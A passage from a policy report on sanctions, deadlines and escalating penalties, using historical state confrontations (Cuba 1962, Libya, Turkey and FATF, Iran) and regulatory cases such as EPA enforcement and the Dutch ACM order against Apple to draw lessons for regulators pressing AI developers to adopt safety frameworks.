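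Hedman's thesis deals with this problem by using success as the outcome. It follows all 245 American sanctions regimes in the dataset over time. Clear termination requirements made success more likely, especially for newly imposed sanctions, and the result was statistically significant. The same feature is therefore associated both with sanctions that end sooner and with sanctions that work. This is reassuring, but the two studies use the same dataset, so they are not independent.

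TIES provides a more independent check. Morgan and Kobayashi included a measure of whether a threat clearly stated what the target had to change. They estimate that a threat with a 15 per cent chance of success would have had about a 42 per cent chance if its demand had been clear and everything else had stayed the same.

Clear demands usually differ from vague ones in other ways too. A sender that wants something small and specific can easily describe it, while one that wants a different government in the target country will often prefer to be vague. A clear demand may therefore succeed because it is modest rather than because it is clear. The African Union's sanctions after coups, for example, demand a return to constitutional order, which is about as clear as a demand can be, and GIGA's three examples each lasted no more than two years. But a shaky new regime that needs recognition from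 its neighbours may also be an unusually easy target.

Causation could also run the other way. Officials have more reason to spell out the final terms when talks are going well, so clear requirements could be a result of approaching success. Hedman's finding that clear requirements matter most for new sanctions is some evidence against this, since talks have had less time to progress. But that finding doesn't address the difference between modest and ambitious demands.

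Either way, the practical advice for a regulator is to write down a clear demand. This takes almost no effort, and earlier sections also recommended demands that are clear because they are modest. More than a third of the American documents that GIGA examined stated no clear objective.

### Review dates and expiry dates

There is little evidence that deadlines make threats more effective. The military threats in Sechser's data rarely came with an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open, and Sechser leaves it to others to test whether deadlines help. The ultimata that Sweijs studied succeeded only slightly more often than Sechser's threats, and the two datasets define their cases differently, so the gap could easily have nothing to do with deadlines.

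Hedman found that sanctions with clear review provisions were, if anything, less likely to succeed, though this result was not consistently significant. Expiry dates had no significant effect. Hedman had expected review provisions to help and expiry dates to hurt.

The result on expiry dates provides almost no evidence. According to GIGA, only 5 per cent of American sanctions decisions contain an expiry date and around 10 per cent a review provision. If those shares hold for Hedman's 245 regimes, about a dozen had an expiry date and about two dozen had a review provision. With only a dozen cases, a large effect in either direction could go undetected. The American record may also contain many nearly identical cases, such as the sanctions over the International Criminal Court. A single decision in Washington could end dozens of those, so together they provide little more evidence than one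 case would.

If the negative result for reviews is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Politicians may insist on reviews mainly when they already doubt that a measure will work. A target may hold out until the review in the hope of relief. Or the reviews may let officials abandon sanctions that would eventually have succeeded. A sender would want to drop reviews in the third case, and perhaps in the second, but not in the first. There is no good way to tell from the data which explanation is right.

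GIGA supports reviews for a different reason, which is that they stop senders from forgetting their own sanctions. The European Union's 1989 arms embargo on China has no review provision or expiry date. It remains formally in force but has practically no effect on European arms sales there. If a regulator left old, unenforced penalties on its books, developers would learn to ignore the new ones.

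The United Nations uses dates much more. Global Observatory's *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014) says UN sanctions can have an expiry date, a commitment to review them, or no fixed term. Most UN cases have both a review provision and clear requirements, and GIGA calls the UN the most disciplined of the senders. Yet its sanctions last seven years on average, compared with eight for the United States, six for the European Union and five for regional organisations. The small difference from the United States is weak evidence that good design shortens sanctions, but most UN sanctions concern armed conflicts, which are among the hardest problems that sanctions are used to address.

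Some UN objectives also have no natural end. Global Observatory lists the protection of civilians and the long-term reform of police and courts. One question in the International Peace Institute's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* is how the Council can link termination wording to objective criteria, so that the target and others can see what would justify lifting a measure. A review date is of limited use if the reviewers have no agreed test to apply, as would be the case with a penalty that lasted until a developer was "responsible".

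When a group of governments imposes a penalty, an expiry date also changes who can end it. UN sanctions with no end date last until the Security Council passes a resolution to lift them. Any of the five permanent members can veto that resolution, even after the target has complied, which makes promises of relief hard to believe. If the sanctions have an expiry date, the Council must pass a resolution to keep them, so a target can escape by persuading one permanent member to veto it.

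Governments acting together against an AI developer would face the same choice, and a developer with a large office in one of their countries could lobby that country's government. They could avoid both problems by letting a majority decide on renewal. They could also rely on the outside certification described earlier and use the expiry date only as a backstop.

### Can pressure reach a disengaged target?

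None of these datasets reports whether the target was replying to the party that threatened it. TIES records who made the threat, what they demanded and how the case ended, so a government that refused after long negotiations and one that never replied can look alike. Sechser left out threats without an explicit demand, because a target that ignored one might simply not have understood it. That rule is sensible for studying threats, but it excludes some of the cases that most resemble a disengaged developer.

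The finding about alliances is the closest thing to evidence. The weaker the diplomatic links between two countries, the worse threats did compared with imposed sanctions. If weak links mean that threats are misunderstood or disbelieved, a third warning letter to a silent developer will probably achieve little, and a small penalty rather more. However, alliances are only a rough measure of working relationships, since two countries without one may still communicate regularly through their embassies.

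Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders and targets of sanctions take little notice of each other, and they suggest that researchers look at how governments enforce sanctions in law and how individual businesses adjust. Their results may be more hopeful here than they first appear, because a penalty that works through legal enforcement and business reactions doesn't need the target to negotiate. If a regulator's order made a developer's customers or bank nervous, they might demand compliance themselves, and the developer would probably respond to them even if it had stopped responding to the regulator.

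## States that had stopped negotiating

Case histories can show what the datasets leave out, including whether the target was still talking when the penalties took effect. In each of six well-known confrontations, negotiations had stalled or the target had stopped keeping its promises, and the sender turned to penalties, deadlines or both. Targets rarely went completely silent. Iran came closest of the six, at one point sending no reports to an international anti-money-laundering body for almost four years.

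Jentleson (2000) observes in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* that some scholars call the sanctions on Iraq, Libya and Iran successes while others call them failures. He warns against crediting sanctions with something that military force achieved, and against writing them off when better handling would have made them work. Here a case counts as a success if the target did most of what the sender demanded without a war. Iran has two rows because it faced two separate sets of deadlines.

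| Case | Demand | Dates and steps | Still talking? | On offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1940–41 | Stop expanding; later, leave China and Indochina | Rising export bans without dates | Yes | Normal trade after full withdrawal | War |
| Cuba, 1962 | Remove Soviet missiles | Blockade, then one day to answer | Yes | No invasion; US missiles to leave Turkey | Soviet Union removed the missiles |
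| Iraq, 1990–91 | Leave Kuwait | Embargo, then 15 January 1991 | Barely | No attack | War |
| Libya, 1992–2003 | Hand over two suspects | Sanctions, one tightening, reviews every 120 days | Yes | Trial in a neutral country; immediate suspension | Handover in 1999 |
| Turkey, 2012–13 | Pass a law on terrorist financing | Four months' notice of suspension | Yes | Only that suspension would not happen | Law passed two weeks early |
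| Iran, 2016–26 | Complete a plan on financial crime | Extensions, then three rising steps | Until 2020, and again from 2024 | Possible suspension of countermeasures | Partial compliance; penalties continue |
| Iran, 2025 | Resume talks, admit inspectors, deal with enriched uranium | 30 days' notice | Yes, but it rejected the terms | Delay of up to six months | UN sanctions returned |

### Japan, 1940 to 1941

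The United States tightened its trade restrictions as Japan advanced, but it never announced a schedule. In July 1940 it restricted exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. In September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it announced a ban on all scrap iron and steel from 16 October. Japan began moving into southern Indochina in July 1941. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and by August American oil shipments had stopped.

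Japan and the United States kept talking until the end, so a lack of communication does not explain the failure. The only firm deadline was one Japan set for itself. Its navy was burning oil it could no longer replace, and on 5 November its leaders decided to go to war unless diplomacy succeeded by 1 December. Japan then offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, considered a three-month truce but dropped the idea. On 26 November he presented terms for a full settlement instead. The United States would release Japan's frozen assets and negotiate a trade agreement if Japan withdrew from Indochina and from China, where its army had been fighting for more than four years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

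George and Simons write that this attempt at coercion "boomeranged". American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its diplomats to reach a deal by 29 November, so American officials knew roughly when Japan would stop waiting, but not where it would strike. A penalty that uses up a target's reserves gives the target its own deadline, which the sender can extend only by easing the penalty.

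### Cuba, 1962

George and Simons distinguish three aims, each harder to achieve than the last: to stop an action, to undo it, and to change the target's government. President Kennedy's blockade of Cuba, which he announced on 22 October 1962 and which took effect two days later, was well suited only to the first. It could keep more Soviet missiles from arriving, but work continued on the ones already there. Kennedy had demanded their removal but had not yet set a deadline, an approach George called try-and-see.

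On the evening of 27 October, hours after a Soviet missile had brought down an American plane over Cuba, the president's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed a commitment by the next day, or it would remove the missiles in Cuba itself. He also offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and promised that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, provided that Moscow kept the promise about Turkey secret. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted over the radio the next morning.

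The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest evidence for a short deadline, but the American threat and concession came in the same conversation, so we cannot tell which one persuaded Khrushchev. Secrecy probably helped both sides, because it spared Khrushchev from yielding to a public ultimatum and Kennedy from defending the trade to his allies or to voters. Even after Khrushchev gave way on the missiles, Kennedy kept the blockade in place until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Soviet bombers as well. The bargain survived this further demand, perhaps because Kennedy had called for the removal of all "offensive" weapons from the start.

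### Iraq, 1990 to 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council told it the same day to withdraw. Four days later the Council imposed an almost total trade embargo. On 29 November it authorised governments to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991. Before that vote, the United States had announced that it was sending enough troops to attack Iraqi forces as well as defend Saudi Arabia.

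Iraq treated the time before the deadline as time to bargain. President Bush offered to exchange visits by foreign ministers between mid-December and 15 January, and Iraq proposed receiving the US Secretary of State on 12 January. Bush refused because that left only three days before the deadline. The ministers met in Geneva on 9 January, where Tariq Aziz declined to accept a letter from Bush to Saddam Hussein. The letter said that Iraq's army would escape destruction if it withdrew, but Bush had ruled out any reward for withdrawing. Bombing began on 17 January. Five weeks later Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for conditional withdrawal, and Bush gave it until noon the next day to start withdrawing unconditionally. The ground war began on 24 February.

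Some people argued at the time that sanctions needed longer, which would make this one of Jentleson's wrongly recorded failures. The embargo had lasted just over five months when the deadline fell. But Iraq endured sanctions for another twelve years, so a few more months would probably not have been enough. The threat of war seems to have failed for a different reason. Saddam may have believed that the attack would come and still expected the Americans to give up first. By Iraq's account, he had told the American ambassador a week before he invaded Kuwait that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

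### Libya, 1992 to 2003

In November 1991 American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans with bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Libya refused to hand them over. From 15 April 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it, and said it would review these measures every 120 days. It tightened them once, from 1 December 1993, by freezing some Libyan assets and banning sales of certain oil equipment to Libya, but it never banned Libyan oil exports.

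Libya had offered early on to accept a trial in a neutral country, but the United States and Britain insisted on holding it in one of their own courts. Roughly twenty review dates passed with no change except that one tightening. In June 1998, African governments announced that they would stop observing the flight ban in September unless the two countries agreed to a neutral venue. On 24 August the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. After months of mediation by Kofi Annan, Nelson Mandela and Saudi Arabia, Libya handed the men over on 5 April 1999. The Council suspended the sanctions the same day, as it had said in 1993 it would. It lifted them for good in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay compensation.

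The reviews achieved very little because the reviewers had nothing new to decide. The senders would not change the venue, Libya would not accept the one they wanted, and every four months the Council could only note that neither side had moved. A regulator could avoid this by requiring officials to bring at least one alternative to each review, such as a heavier penalty or a different way to comply. The promise of immediate suspension was more useful because it gave Libya a definite benefit from the handover, although the argument over compensation was far from settled.

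### Turkey and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It cannot fine anyone. Instead it publishes lists of countries with weak laws, and banks and investors treat those countries as riskier. The lists work as a graduated sanction:

1. On the "grey list", a country agrees to a dated plan to fix its laws, and FATF supervises it more closely.
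2. On the "black list", FATF asks governments to make their banks check the country's transactions with extra care.
3. For the worst cases on the black list, FATF also asks for countermeasures, such as refusing to let the country's banks open branches abroad.

Most countries in this process eventually comply. According to the summaries in *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor FIN-FSA, six countries left the grey list in 2026 and four joined it.

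Turkey was a member of FATF, so FATF could also threaten to suspend it. An evaluation in February 2007 had found serious gaps in Turkish law. Turkey fixed some of them, but FATF (2012) complained that it had made no progress on terrorist financing after more than five years and "a series of graduated measures". In June 2012 FATF said it would begin to discuss suspending Turkey if nothing had changed by October. That October, it said it would suspend Turkey on 22 February 2013 unless Turkey corrected its definition of the crime of financing terrorism and created a legal way to identify and freeze terrorists' assets.

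The government had sent a bill to parliament's justice commission in October 2011, but it had sat there for over a year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Parliament approves bill on terror financing*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Panel approves bill for prevention of terrorism financing* reports that the justice minister now told the commission Turkey would go on the "black list" if the bill did not pass by 22 February. This was a harsher penalty than FATF had threatened. Parliament passed the bill on 7 February, the president signed it on the 15th, and FATF (2013) announced on the 22nd that it would not suspend Turkey.

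When FATF threatened to suspend Turkey, it had never suspended a member, and it did not do so until it suspended Russia in 2023. But in 2000 it had given Austria a similar warning, with a deadline, over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria had agreed to abolish them. Turkey therefore had some reason to believe the threat.

Supporters of the enforcement pyramid and supporters of heavy early penalties can both cite this case. A single deadline with a serious consequence achieved in four months what five years of small steps had not. But the small steps had made clear to everyone what was missing, and they made suspension look fair when it came.

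Turkey did the minimum. According to a commentary published by the Turkish think tank TEPAV, the law did not quite meet FATF's request because it did not provide for automatic asset freezes. FATF agreed that shortcomings remained and asked for a progress report before its June meeting. In mid-2014 Turkey was still on the grey list, awaiting an inspection that Daily Sabah (2014) expected that September. It came off the list later that year, went back on in October 2021, and came off again in June 2024.

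### Iran's expired action plan

Iran promised FATF in June 2016 that it would carry out a plan of reforms, and FATF suspended its countermeasures in return. King's College London notes that FATF extended the suspension in 2017 and again in February 2018, although the plan had expired that January with most of it undone. The next six meetings went like this:

| Meeting | Decision | Threat for the next date |
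|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Continue the suspension | "Appropriate and necessary actions" |
| October 2018 | Continue the suspension | "Further steps" |
| February 2019 | Continue the suspension | Closer inspection of Iranian banks' foreign branches |
| June 2019 | Impose that inspection | More reporting and outside audits |
| October 2019 | Impose those as well | Full countermeasures |
| February 2020 | Restore full countermeasures | None |

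FATF's *Public Statement* (2018) of June and its October statement that year threatened Iran with unspecified consequences. From its *Public Statement* (2019) of February onwards, FATF used something close to a model staged deadline, naming each consequence in advance and imposing it on time. Its October 2019 statement also reduced the immediate demand to joining two UN conventions, one against organised crime and one against the financing of terrorism.

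Yet Iran had done more while the threats were vague. It amended one law in August 2018 and another in January 2019, but added only a set of regulations once the penalties began. One likely reason is that Iran dealt with the easiest items first. Parliament had passed the bills on the two conventions, but the Expediency Council, which settles disputes over legislation, had not approved them. According to The Iran Primer, some hardliners feared the reforms would limit Iran's support for Hezbollah, Hamas and other armed groups.

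FATF also had little relief to offer by then. The United States had reimposed its own sanctions in 2018, and these had largely cut Iran off from the world's banks, as Firstpost points out. Complying with FATF would not have ended those sanctions. FATF's members also disagreed. A European official quoted in the same article said that the United States wanted the toughest position and that China and Russia wanted something more flexible. In The Express Tribune's *FATF places Iran on terror financing blacklist*, a diplomat describes the decision of February 2020 as "a sort of a fudge".

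After that, Iran stopped reporting to FATF for almost four years, despite facing its heaviest penalty. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) lists no report from Iran between February 2020 and January 2024. The five reports that followed, up to November 2025, brought no material change.

Iran acted again in 2025, when the Expediency Council approved both conventions with reservations. Radio Farda (2026) quotes President Masoud Pezeshkian as saying that Iran could not get sanctions lifted without settling the FATF question. FATF judged the reservations too broad. Iran's financial intelligence centre gave a more encouraging account, saying that FATF had rejected its arguments on five of ten reservations but upgraded eight of the 24 unfinished items to partly accepted. FIN-FSA reports that FATF found limited progress in October 2026 and kept the countermeasures.

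The termination requirements may be part of the problem. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2020) said that if Iran ratified the conventions, FATF would "decide on next steps, including whether to suspend countermeasures". FATF used almost the same words in 2026. Libya knew that a handover would suspend its sanctions at once, whereas Iran could expect only that FATF would meet again to decide.

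Myanmar shows a different weakness in FATF's deadlines. Its plan expired in September 2021, and FATF put it on the black list in October 2022 without countermeasures. A May 2026 notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) repeats FATF's warning that it would consider countermeasures if it saw "no further progress" by June. In June FATF noted some progress and moved the deadline to October, and after the October meeting Myanmar still faced only extra checks. Under that wording, almost any progress is enough to avoid countermeasures, and if there is none, FATF has promised only to consider them. A regulator that gives a developer more time would do better to specify which document it expects by the new deadline.

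### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Security Council lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran under the 2015 agreement, but kept a way to restore them that became known as snapback. United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains how it worked:

1. Any party to the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance".
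2. This started a period of 30 days.
3. The old sanctions returned at the end of it unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief.

The Council had to vote to keep the sanctions relief, so Britain, France or the United States could end it with a veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran.

The senders' power to do this was temporary, because the UN Security Council (2015) had provided that all the terms of its resolution would end ten years after the agreement's adoption day. That made the last day 18 October 2025 (Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*). To leave room for the 30 days, a sender had to act by 18 September. This gave Iran some reason to stall until then and the Europeans a strong reason to prevent it.

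In July 2025 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran a single extension if it met three conditions, which the German Federal Foreign Office describes as "fair and achievable". Iran had to resume direct talks with the United States, comply again with its inspection obligations, and address its stock of highly enriched uranium. Their ministers gave Iran until the end of August, in a letter quoted by The National (2025). On 28 August the three countries started the process of reimposing sanctions. Nichols (2025) reported that a day later they were still offering to delay the sanctions by up to six months on the same conditions.

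Iran's ambassador replied that the conditions "should be the outcome of negotiations, not the starting point", according to The Express Tribune (2025), and asked for a short extension without conditions. Iran also had grounds to distrust the offer, because Israel had begun bombing it on 13 June, two days before a planned round of talks with the United States, and the United States had joined nine days later. On 9 September Iran agreed with the UN's nuclear inspectors on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans wanted more. On 19 September the Council declined to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

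The mechanism therefore worked as its drafters intended, but Iran did not comply. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* reports that a UN official told the Council in December 2025 that Iran had given inspectors "no information" on its enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a truce that summer soon collapsed. In September the board of the UN's nuclear agency voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the British envoy as saying that Iran had kept inspectors out of all but one of its nuclear sites since June 2025.

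Enforcement has also been poor. Russia and China deny that the sanctions legally returned. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the committee meant to oversee them is paralyzed. Later in September, the two countries vetoed a proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions (*Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The clause prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but the states that imposed them have needed new votes to enforce them. A regulator with an automatic penalty should check that it can also collect the penalty without a new decision.

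By late 2026, the argument over UN sanctions had become part of a war. In November, President Trump said new strikes were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). Later that month he said Iran had not offered acceptable terms. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted on keeping the uranium in the country and wanted guarantees against another war (Pakistan Times, *Trump says Iran wants to end war*, 2026). In early December, mediators were still trying to restart the talks.

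### Which conditions mattered

Four conditions might separate the successes from the failures. The next table shows how far each one held when the target made its choice. The pattern probably looks neater than it was, because anyone filling in the table already knows how the cases ended.

| Case | Demand cost the target little | Tolerable way out | Believed next step | United senders | Target complied |
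|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cuba | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq | No | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Libya | Fairly little | From August 1998 | No | No | Yes |
| Turkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Iran and FATF | Disputed | Doubtful | From 2019 | No | Partly |
| Iran and the UN | No | Disputed | Yes | No | No |

A narrow demand helped in Turkey and Libya, but a clear demand can still be a very large one. Anybody could check whether Iraqi troops had left Kuwait, but leaving meant giving up a whole country. Iranian hardliners saw the two conventions, which looked like paperwork to FATF, as a threat to alliances built over decades. A large demand can still succeed if the alternative is bad enough and the target gets something in return. Khrushchev gave up a major military deployment in Cuba six days after Kennedy's speech.

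Of the four, a next step that the target believes will come has the weakest record. Japan's leaders were sure that the embargo would keep draining their oil, which is why they attacked when they did. Iran knew the date on which UN sanctions would return and still did not give in. Libya handed over its suspects in 1999, when the threat was fading because African governments had begun to abandon the flight ban. If threats alone decided these cases, Libya would have given in around 1993, when the threat was stronger.

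Unity among the countries imposing sanctions also seems to matter much more for keeping a penalty effective than for persuading the target to yield. The coalition against Iraq was one of the broadest ever, but it failed to get Iraq out of Kuwait without a war. In Libya, the coalition's collapse probably helped, because it pushed the United States and Britain to offer a trial venue they had refused for years. Divisions did more harm over Iran, where Russia and China could block enforcement.

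The remaining condition, a tolerable way out, fits the results best but is also the easiest to infer from them after the fact. Bush thought Iraq had one, since it could have withdrawn with its army and government intact. The Europeans thought their offer gave Iran one too, but both targets disagreed. If "tolerable" means only that the target accepted, the condition can't explain why the target did.

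A better test, which a sender can apply before the deadline, is whether the terms resemble something the target has already proposed. Libya had suggested a neutral venue years before it got one. Khrushchev had asked for both the pledge on Cuba and the removal of the missiles in Turkey. The Turkish government had written its own bill. In the cases that failed, the sender turned down the target's latest proposal, whether that was Japan's offer on southern Indochina, Saddam's attempt to link Kuwait to other Middle Eastern disputes, or Iran's request for an extension without conditions. Some of those refusals were surely right, since accepting Saddam's terms would have rewarded an invasion. But a regulator can look through a developer's policies and letters for a form of compliance the developer has already said it could accept, and build the demand around that.

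### Governments and companies

The most violent of these cases are the least applicable to AI companies. Saddam, Japan's generals and Iran's hardliners were defending conquests, alliances or their own hold on power. In Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026), Araghchi calls the damage from sanctions "a cost to pay for our sovereignty". An AI company's managers are mostly risking money, market position and their jobs, and shareholders are unlikely to accept years of losses for a cause like sovereignty. A founder who controls the company's votes and believes its work will decide the future may be closer to Araghchi's position.

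A company also has options that a state lacks. It can leave a market, sell itself or appeal to a court, and a regulator can seize its money without going to war. But like Japan, a company may be tempted to act before the deadline. A developer that expects an order in March blocking a model's release may release the model in February, so a regulator planning such an order should make sure it can impose a temporary one on the day it announces the deadline.

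Internal politics is probably the closest parallel between these states and AI developers. In Turkey the law was already drafted, and an outside deadline gave the justice minister a reason to insist on it. In Iran, Pezeshkian also wanted a settlement with FATF, but others who thought they would lose by it could delay or weaken it. A developer whose safety staff have a finished framework waiting for approval is in roughly Turkey's position, and a firm date may be all they need. If the person blocking the framework runs the company's most profitable product, the same date will have much less effect unless the penalty falls on that product.

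Turkey is also the closest match in other ways. The demand was for a document, the main penalty was loss of standing among its peers, and the target was slow but not hostile or silent. A sender that copies this approach should likewise expect a text that arrives shortly before the deadline and barely covers the listed points. FATF's request for a progress report before its next meeting is also worth copying, because a developer that has just published a thin framework is otherwise likely to leave it unchanged.

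## Companies and public bodies under rising penalties

Turkey is a single country that had a bill ready when its deadline arrived, so its case is weak evidence about a regulator facing many companies. Two American programmes raised penalties in steps on thousands of factories and schools, enough cases to estimate the effect of the steps. Disputes with single companies don't allow such estimates, but their timetables give some idea of whether a firm gave in because of the penalty it had paid, the next one it expected, or the loss of a market.

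### Repeat polluters

The EPA, which runs the sanctions clock for American states, also enforces the Clean Air Act against individual plants such as refineries and power stations. It treats plants that have broken the rules more severely than the rest, and it reserves the worst treatment for "high priority violators", which are mostly serious or repeat offenders. Between 2007 and 2013, the average quarter looked like this:

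| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance that the plant invests in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

A plant leaves the last group only when it has fixed every outstanding violation, including small ones that would never have put it there. One Texas refinery entered the group in 2011 after a closed valve caused a benzene leak. When it had another small release the next year, regulators doubled the fine because it was in the group. They kept fining the refinery until it had made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to ordinary scrutiny.

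Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of this escalation using records of 107,705 plants. They inferred from the timing of each plant's investments how much its operator wanted to avoid fines, inspections and repairs, then simulated other rules. In these simulations, if the EPA had charged every violator the same fine and collected the same total, pollution damage would have been 164 per cent higher. To keep damage at its existing level with a flat fine, the agency would have had to collect 519 per cent more in fines.

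This is because cleanup costs differ between plants, and the EPA may not set fines according to those costs. When fines rise, a plant with cheap repairs makes them early, and one with expensive repairs makes them once it faces the highest fines. A flat fine that raises the same total is too small to make plants with expensive repairs carry them out. In their 2018 working paper, whose figures differ slightly, Blundell and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of plants would end up as high priority violators under the flat fine, compared with 1.3 per cent under the existing system.

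Plants in this study were responding to future penalties. On average, a plant treated a major investment as equivalent to about $480,000 in fines. Each quarter as a high priority violator cost it roughly $19,000, counting both the fine and the status itself, so it would take more than six years in that status to equal the investment. Investing made sense only because the penalties would continue until the plant had fixed everything.

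The simulations give some support to a heavy first penalty. Charging violators for all the extra damage they did, with no escalation, cut pollution damage by 13 per cent but required fines 182 times as high. A regulator that faced no consequences for imposing fines might well prefer that policy, but the EPA would lose political support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. Doubling only the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by less than 3 per cent, so the existing escalation was probably steep enough.

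These results all come from a model in which plants cannot close or move to escape a fine. The flat-fine version also removes the stigma of being a high priority violator, so the gain is not due to fines alone. Regulators also have time to work through the steps with ordinary air pollution, but they may not with a dangerous AI model.

### Struggling schools

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 set similar escalating consequences for public bodies. American schools that received federal money for poorer pupils had to bring enough pupils up to a test standard each year, and each further failure brought a heavier consequence. Schools that barely missed the target resemble those that barely met it, so comparing their pupils' progress the next year gives a rough estimate of each step's effect. The results below are for North Carolina between 2002 and 2009, in hundredths of a standard deviation,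 a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

| Failure | Usual consequence | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | A threat of the next step | Maths up by 3 to 5; nothing clear in reading |
| Second | Pupils may transfer to a better school | Nothing clear |
| Third | Free tutoring for poorer pupils | Nothing clear |
| Fourth | "Corrective action", a mild form of reorganisation | Nothing clear overall |
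| Fifth | The school must write a restructuring plan | Reading down by about 6 (borderline); nothing clear in maths |
| Sixth | The school must carry out the plan | Maths up by 5.5; reading perhaps up by 2.6 |

These effects are small, and the estimate of 5 for the first threat depends a good deal on how many schools near the cutoff one includes. The first warning and the last penalty did some good, but the three penalties in between did almost nothing, which counts against the assumption that each further step adds pressure. A school that has been through two painless penalties also has less reason to fear a third.

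The last step seems to have worked mainly by changing the school, and much less as a threat. Schools at the fifth failure knew that restructuring came next, and they did not improve. Once they had to carry out the plan, teacher turnover rose by 3 to 5 percentage points from about 20 per cent, and more head teachers left the job. By then the schools had probably tried what they knew how to do. If a developer is unable to comply, a consequence that supplies what it lacks might do more than another fine. For example, an outside team could test its models at the developer's expense.

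### Apple and the capped fine

In the Netherlands, Apple made dating apps take payments through its own system, forbade them to mention other ways to pay, and usually kept 30 per cent of each sale. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) judged all of this an abuse of Apple's market power. The timetable below is from ACM's *Invordering last onder dwangsom Apple* (2022), its decision to collect the penalties, and from the statements it made along the way:

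1. On 24 August 2021, ACM gave Apple two months to change its terms, with a penalty of €10 million for each week of delay, up to €100 million.
2. On 24 December, a court halved both figures, suspended the demand about commission, and ruled that no penalties would accrue before 15 January 2022.
3. On 14 January, Apple sent ACM a compliance plan and put a form online where dating companies could register their interest. ACM replied that a plan was not a change of terms.
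4. On 7 February, ACM received new terms, which obliged dating companies to build a separate app for the Dutch store if they wanted another payment system. A week later ACM called this unnecessary and unreasonable.
5. On 26 March, the tenth weekly penalty fell due, and the total reached the maximum of €50 million.
6. On 27 March, Apple sent a better proposal. It published revised terms three days later, and in June ACM accepted them.

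Apple therefore acted the day after the penalties ran out. The money it had already paid does little to explain that. Apple's worldwide sales in its 2022 financial year were about $394 billion, so a weekly penalty of €5 million was less than eight minutes' revenue. In February, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said that Apple "essentially prefers paying periodic fines" to obeying, according to Reuters' *EU's Vestager says tech giants may prefer fines to compliance, cites Apple*. Apple replied that it was making the changes the law required while protecting its users.

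A cap on penalties limits the target's total loss, so a long delay can be more profitable than a short one. Suppose a developer gains 10 a quarter from delay, as in the earlier examples, and is certain to be penalized 15 a quarter, up to a total of 30. It loses 10 overall if it delays two quarters, breaks even at three, and gains 10 at four.

| Quarters of delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
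| Gain from delay | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Total penalty | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Net result | −5 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

A developer that would otherwise have complied at once now does better by holding out if it can do so for more than three quarters, because it pays a total of 30 however long it delays. But if it expects a second order on the same terms to begin as soon as the first runs out, it would expect to lose 5 a quarter for as long as the orders continued.

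On 28 March, ACM said that it might impose another order, possibly with higher penalties, if Apple's new proposal fell short. This warning came a day too late to have prompted the proposal, but Apple probably expected it. PYMNTS's *Apple Now Faces $55M in Fines From Dutch Regulators* gives another possible reason for the proposal. The week before, EU institutions had agreed on a law that would force Apple to allow other payment systems across the EU, so Apple had less to gain by resisting in the Netherlands. Apple had also been talking to ACM throughout, so it may simply have used all the time covered by the penalties it had paid.

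Dutch law requires a maximum in every order of this type, so ACM could not have left it out. But ACM could have announced at the start that a second, heavier order would follow on the day the first reached its maximum. A regulator with the same constraint could do that for an AI developer, and would lose nothing if the developer complied.

Apple also complained that the order was unclear. One clause forbade Apple to disadvantage dating companies for choosing another payment system. In its decision on Apple's objections, *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt op de bezwaren van Apple* (2023), ACM admitted that the clause was somewhat general, because nobody can anticipate every way around a demand. The clause let ACM reject the separate app even though the order did not mention one. A demand that a developer publish a safety framework may need a similar clause, perhaps one ruling out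 conditions that would make the framework meaningless.

### X, OpenAI and the loss of a market

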